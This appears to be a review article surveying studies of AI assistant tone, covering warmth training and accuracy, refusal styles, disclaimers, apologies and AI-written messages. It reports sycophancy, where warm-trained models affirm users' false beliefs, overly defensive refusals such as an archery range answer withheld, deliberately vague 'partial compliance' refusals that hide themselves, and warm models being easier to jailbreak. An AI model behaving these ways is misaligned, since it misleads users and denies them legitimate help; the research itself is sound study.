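The estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Sadness had the clearest effect, increasing the gap by 60%. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly. For every 100 questions, warmth training would add about 7 wrong answers if the user only asked the question, and about 12 if the user also mentioned feeling sad. The people most likely to want a warm assistant may therefore get the least accurate answers.

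#### Cold models and other controls

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

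The comparison between the warm and cold versions is good evidence that training in general was not the cause, though their replies may differ in more than warmth. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version. The Llama and Qwen versions had identical settings.

Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. A general loss of ability also seems an unlikely explanation, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

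A system prompt telling a model to be warm affected accuracy less, and less consistently, than training it to be warm. But with the prompt, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 for Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs.

### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Similar results from five models, and from both training and prompting, suggest that the loss of accuracy is not specific to one model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships. A model that learned from human writing may therefore associate warmth with agreement. Raters who rewarded warmth over correctness could have strengthened the association. Neither explanation requires the warm training examples to contain errors. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve every fact when it rewrote messages for those examples, and they checked 50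 of the results.

The researchers' definition of warmth may still have contributed to the loss of reliability. In their instructions for rewriting, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they asked GPT-4o to write as if to a trusted friend, offering "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and "acknowledging and validating" users' feelings. The models therefore learned validation and friendliness together, and we cannot tell from the experiment which of them made the models less reliable. The researchers also selected conversations for a balance of topics, not for cases where an assistant kindly tells a user that they are wrong. A model could learn from these examples to sound supportive without learning how to disagree supportively.

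Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a similar idea for safety. They report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. They rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming them down. This reduced the problem in experiments on four models, which suggests that at least part of the loss of safety came from the training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but a model that refuses plain requests can still be jailbroken.

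A remedy for jailbreaks may not keep a model accurate when a sad user says something false. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they did not test this. OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy after adding phrases like "Good question" to GPT-5, which suggests that small amounts of warmth can do little harm to accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore looks like a common result of how developers teach warmth, and no experiment has shown it to be unavoidable.

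To measure how many of a warm model's errors better training examples could prevent, researchers could train two versions of a model on equally warm conversations, but include many kind corrections of users' mistakes in only one set. If readers found both versions equally warm, but the one trained on the corrections made fewer errors with sad or mistaken users, the training examples would be at least part of the cause.

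## Corporate tone, disclaimers and perceived honesty

Users also judge whether an assistant is being honest with them, and a corporate tone, with its stock apologies and routine disclaimers, could easily affect that judgment. Researchers have tested parts of this tone, such as the wording of refusals, much more often than the tone as a whole.

### What studies mean by honesty

Questionnaires about honesty can ask about at least four different qualities:

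| Quality | What people judge |
|---|---|
| Sincerity | Whether the speaker means what it says |
| Integrity, or moral trust | Whether the speaker has good principles and does not deceive |
| Objectivity | Whether bias or self-interest has shaped the answer |
| Candour | Whether the speaker would say something unwelcome |

A reply can seem objective without seeming sincere or candid. Suppose an assistant gives someone the wrong departure time and they miss a train. It then writes, "We apologise for any inconvenience. Timetables may change, so please check with the operator." This may seem objective because it is neutral and contains no false statement. But it probably seems insincere, because the same words would fit many other complaints, and it lacks candour because it never admits the mistake. "I gave you the wrong time" would seem more sincere and more candid.

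All four are impressions, which can be wrong. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described chatbots that took their side as objective. Yu and Rau came closer to measuring candour by asking in their questionnaire whether the AI would have agreed even if the user had clearly been wrong, but participants could only guess.

Some studies combine honesty with other qualities when they measure trust. *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of chatbot personality, measures trust with ten statements. Some are about honesty, such as "The chatbot is deceptive" and "The chatbot has integrity", and others are about performance, such as "The chatbot is dependable". If a formal manner made a chatbot seem one point more dependable and reliable, but also one point more deceptive and one point lower in integrity, the average would not change, and a study that reported only the average would find that formality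 had no effect on trust.

Sincerity is a further problem because it normally means that someone's words match their feelings. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, asks whether systems without emotional states or moral agency can meaningfully make amends. People who rate a chatbot's sincerity may therefore be judging something else, such as how natural its wording sounds or whether it has understood what went wrong.

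### A defensive preamble

The two replies about a long archery shot in OpenAI's March 2026 announcement show how a self-protective opening can separate these qualities. GPT-5.2 Instant began with "Yes" but refused to help with a real target, saying this could make a weapon more effective. It then listed five kinds of help it could offer, including a simulator for a game or story. It used the word "safe" four times and ended with a question about whether the user meant fiction, physics or real archery.

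Besides asking for details, GPT-5.3 Instant gave the standard formula for an arrow's range without air resistance,

R = v² sin(2θ) / g,

where v is the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 91 metres per second and 45 degrees, this gives about 845 metres. The model added that air resistance limits real arrows to roughly 200–350 metres.

OpenAI described preambles of this kind as "overly defensive or moralizing". The older reply's preamble is honest in telling the user early on what the model will not do. But the restriction is hard to understand, because the reply then gives the same formula and offers to calculate the range from the user's own figures. An archer could reasonably conclude that the warning was there to protect OpenAI. The newer reply is more candid on a point that matters to an archer, because it says that very long shots are probably impossible.

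OpenAI published no user ratings of this pair. Ratings could not have isolated the preamble's effect on perceived honesty anyway, because the replies differ in stance as well as tone.

### How people react to refusals

"As an AI language model, I cannot" was once the best-known phrase in the default voice of AI assistants. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) tested four ways of refusing a request: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and one that diverted the user to something else. One of its two studies covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests its rules did not allow. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting ones. The results are therefore evidence against unexplained refusals more than against the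 phrase itself.

A larger experiment added a choice between refusing and answering in full. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight replies. The researchers gave every participant a harmless motive for some questions and a harmful one for others. In one case, the participant was collecting classic jokes either for a light-hearted book or to adapt them into something offensive. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each question:

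- **Direct refusal.** The reply declines and gives no reason.
- **Explanation.** The reply declines and says why.
- **Redirection.** The reply declines, then offers related information.
- **Partial compliance.** The reply gives general information but leaves out the useful details, without saying that it is refusing.
- **Full compliance.** The reply answers the question completely.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Among the refusals, they disliked the direct one most. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the model again less than half as much as direct refusal did. Whether a reply matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than anything else, while their assigned motive made almost no difference.

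#### The refusal that hides itself

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but it raises a problem of honesty. They define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and say it creates an illusion of compliance. Participants still rated it as more transparent than a direct refusal, even though a refusal is more open about the fact that the model is withholding something.

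This would be a poor model for an assistant meant to be honest. Anthropic's constitution, for instance, asks Claude to avoid being deliberately vague. A developer could keep most of what participants liked by giving the same general information and adding one sentence on what the reply leaves out. The experiment did not test such a reply, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain.

The five kinds of reply also differ in how much information they contain, which limits what the comparison shows about tone. Participants may have preferred partial compliance because it was more informative. They were also playing a role, and someone who really needed the missing details might be much less pleased with a vague answer.

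Current training may discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and a GPT-4o judge score the same replies, and partial compliance often ranked last among the types of refusal. Several of these scorers ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was harmful. The nine assistants they tested seldom used partial compliance. As with hedging and flattery, the reward models' scores differ from users' preferences.

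#### From apology to moral judgement

Refusals have changed since Wester and colleagues' study, when they usually included the short apology that Mu and colleagues required. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of the refusals that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* examined. By early 2026 the figure was 0–4%.

The reasons that models give now tend to be moral ones. The study put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason offered:

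| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The model's rules or policies | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

The older models in the group, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, mostly gave no reason for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason in 92% of its refusals.

This change could raise or lower perceived integrity. Citing company policy places responsibility on the company, as when a clerk blames head office. Giving a moral reason presents the decision as the model's own, which may seem more principled but also implies that the user asked for something shameful. Zappavigna's (2025) analysis of chatbot refusals, *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that they raised the moral stakes despite their apologetic openings. The apology may therefore have softened a judgement that newer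 models deliver without it.

A sympathetic refusal can also imply a judgement about the user. When a user asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. The researchers coded this as empathy but pointed out that it treats the request as a sign of illness. They did not ask users to rate any of the refusals, so the effect on perceived honesty is still unknown.

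### Disclaimers on every answer

A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. It might make them more careful in general or make the company seem more honest, but there is little evidence for either effect.

In an experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a chatbot's advice about sunscreen that contains nanoparticles. Half of them had first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its advice. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed a memory check on what they had been told about the data, but excluding them did not change the result.

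A small exploratory study suggests disclaimers may even reassure some people. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about money, health or AI. Some paragraphs had a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them. In written comments, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

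Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. It is plausible that a warning could make an assistant seem more candid without leading anyone to check the answer. But the evidence is a few comments, and the study's main measure was unreliable, since participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version. People evidently cannot report very well how much a disclaimer affects them.

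Showing warnings more selectively might help. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested several ways of reducing overreliance, including a fixed disclaimer like ChatGPT's, suggests that such disclaimers may work best for new users or short conversations. It also proposes showing them only when errors are especially likely. A disclaimer used that way is more like a hedge on a particular answer, and in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, hedges did lower people's confidence.

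### When a chatbot apologises for a mistake

Stock apologies are more likely to seem sincere when the assistant has actually done something wrong. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people compared three kinds of apology after a chatbot had shown bias, made something up or got a fact wrong. The apologies were a standard formula (rote), an acknowledgement of the effect on the user (empathic) and an account of what had happened (explanatory). Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology.

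This preference fits the results on refusals, where people also objected most to replies that gave no reason. However, a language model often cannot reliably identify why it made a mistake, so its explanation may be as invented as the original error. An apology that sounds more honest because it explains the mistake could therefore be less honest than a plain "I was wrong".

*AI Apology* (2024), a review of earlier research, connects perceived sincerity to delivery. In one study it covers, people were dissatisfied with a chatbot's apology because it seemed unnatural. In another, a sincere apology made the system seem more likeable and intelligent. Self-deprecating humour could make an apology seem more sincere, but a joke in place of an apology seemed insincere. These results give developers a reason to avoid stock wording, but they also show that people can judge an apology sincere because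 of how the system performs it.

### Formal and friendly wording

Few studies change only the formality of a chatbot's language. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close. Participants had to find an embassy on a map. Two groups got directions from a chatbot called NAVI, which was warm and encouraging for one group and brief, without social niceties, for the other. Both versions gave the same route. A third group had written instructions and no chatbot.

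People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the direct one, and more likely to find the embassy using it. The group with written instructions did best. But the friendly version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and added remarks about local landmarks. Those differences could explain its advantage over the direct version even if warmth had no effect. The direct version was also brisk rather than corporate, since it left out the polite padding typical of customer service language.

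Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) compared three styles of chatbot feedback intended to encourage behavior change. Polite feedback provoked less reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to restrict their freedom, but participants also found it unsurprising and unengaging. A company that mainly wants to avoid offending anyone could therefore have good reason to choose a voice that many people find dull.

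#### The experiment that would isolate corporate tone

None of these studies shows whether corporate tone by itself makes an assistant seem less honest. In the closest one, Cheng and colleagues' experiment on disputes, a neutral, machine-like tone had much the same effect as a warm one. But neutral wording differs from a company's polite, self-protective wording, and no participant was waiting for the assistant to admit a fault.

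A proper test would use pairs of replies that assert exactly the same things:

| Situation | Corporate wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant lacks information | "Unfortunately, I am unable to access that information at this time." | "I can't see that." |
| The assistant made a mistake | "I apologise for any confusion. The correct figure is 40." | "I got that wrong. The figure is 40." |
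| The assistant will not help | "I'm afraid I'm not able to assist with this request." | "I won't help with this." |

Even these pairs need adjusting. Someone who writes "any confusion" admits less than someone who writes "I got that wrong", and "not able" implies inability, while "won't" expresses a choice. Small differences of stance like these may account for much of why corporate language seems dishonest. The researchers would therefore need one set of pairs that independent readers judged identical in meaning and another in which the corporate version was evasive. If the corporate versions lowered ratings only in the second set, people would be objecting to evasion rather than formality.

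Participants should rate sincerity, integrity, objectivity and candour separately. Some should talk to the assistant for several weeks, because a phrase that seems polite once may seem false the twentieth time. Large experiments can test such small differences in wording. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) varied whether a system called itself "I" or "the system" in an experiment with 2,165 people.

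### When people send messages in this voice

Many people now use assistants to write to colleagues and friends, sending the assistant's wording under their own names. How a message sounds can change what the reader thinks of the sender, and so can knowing that AI helped write it.

In the best-known study of workplace messages, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about managers' use of AI in emails, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* Respondents often found AI-assisted messages professional, but they trusted managers less when AI had done a medium or large part of the writing. The emails were congratulatory messages, whose value depends largely on sincerity. ScienceBlog reports that only 40% to 52% of employees viewed supervisors who relied heavily on AI as sincere. Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI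 to write emails seen as less sincere*, adds that such managers seemed less caring and competent.

These ratings show that a message can become more polished while its sender loses credibility. But respondents knew how much help the manager had received, so the polish may not have caused the loss.

Other experiments hold the wording constant. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, ran two studies with 399 people in all. In the first, participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend, John, and then read a message from him that either apologised for the event's failure or blamed them for it. ChatGPT had written both messages. Half also saw a label saying AI had helped write parts of the message.

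Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate as John did, on scales from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score for how strongly the message suggests warmth:

score = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person).

A score of 0.5 means that the message gives no information about John's character. Suppose someone rates an unlabelled apology 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, which gives a score of 0.8. If the label changes the ratings to 7 and 3, the score falls to 0.7. For a message that blames the reader, the label might raise the score from 0.3 to 0.4. These numbers are invented, but Khadpe and colleagues did find that the label moved the scores for both kinds of message towards 0.5.

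So the label made John's words weaker evidence of what he was like, rather than simply making him look bad. In the second study, the label made senders of thanks and apologies seem less warm, but not senders of boasts and blame. People may escape some of the blame for an accusation if they let AI write it, just as they lose some of the credit for an apology.

In two experiments described by the University of Michigan, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 people AI-written messages, including an emailed apology. They told some participants that AI had written the message, some that a human had, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing, and most of that group never considered that AI might be involved. Participants who knew about the AI judged the sender more harshly. Since everyone read the same words, the harsher judgments came from knowing about the AI rather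 than from the tone.

The penalty appears to be widespread. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found it both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for those it only helped to write. According to a University of Guelph summary, a study by Scott Claessens and colleagues found that people tolerate AI help with practical tasks such as coding but punish it in love letters, apologies and wedding vows, where they see a lack of effort. Admitting to using AI and explaining that one had edited the result did little to reduce the penalty.

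These findings give senders an awkward incentive to conceal the AI's help, because those who disclose it seem less sincere. The advantage of concealment may not last. As more people learn to recognise the default voice, its phrases could have the same effect as the label in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, and readers would then discount an apology in that style even if the sender had written every word.
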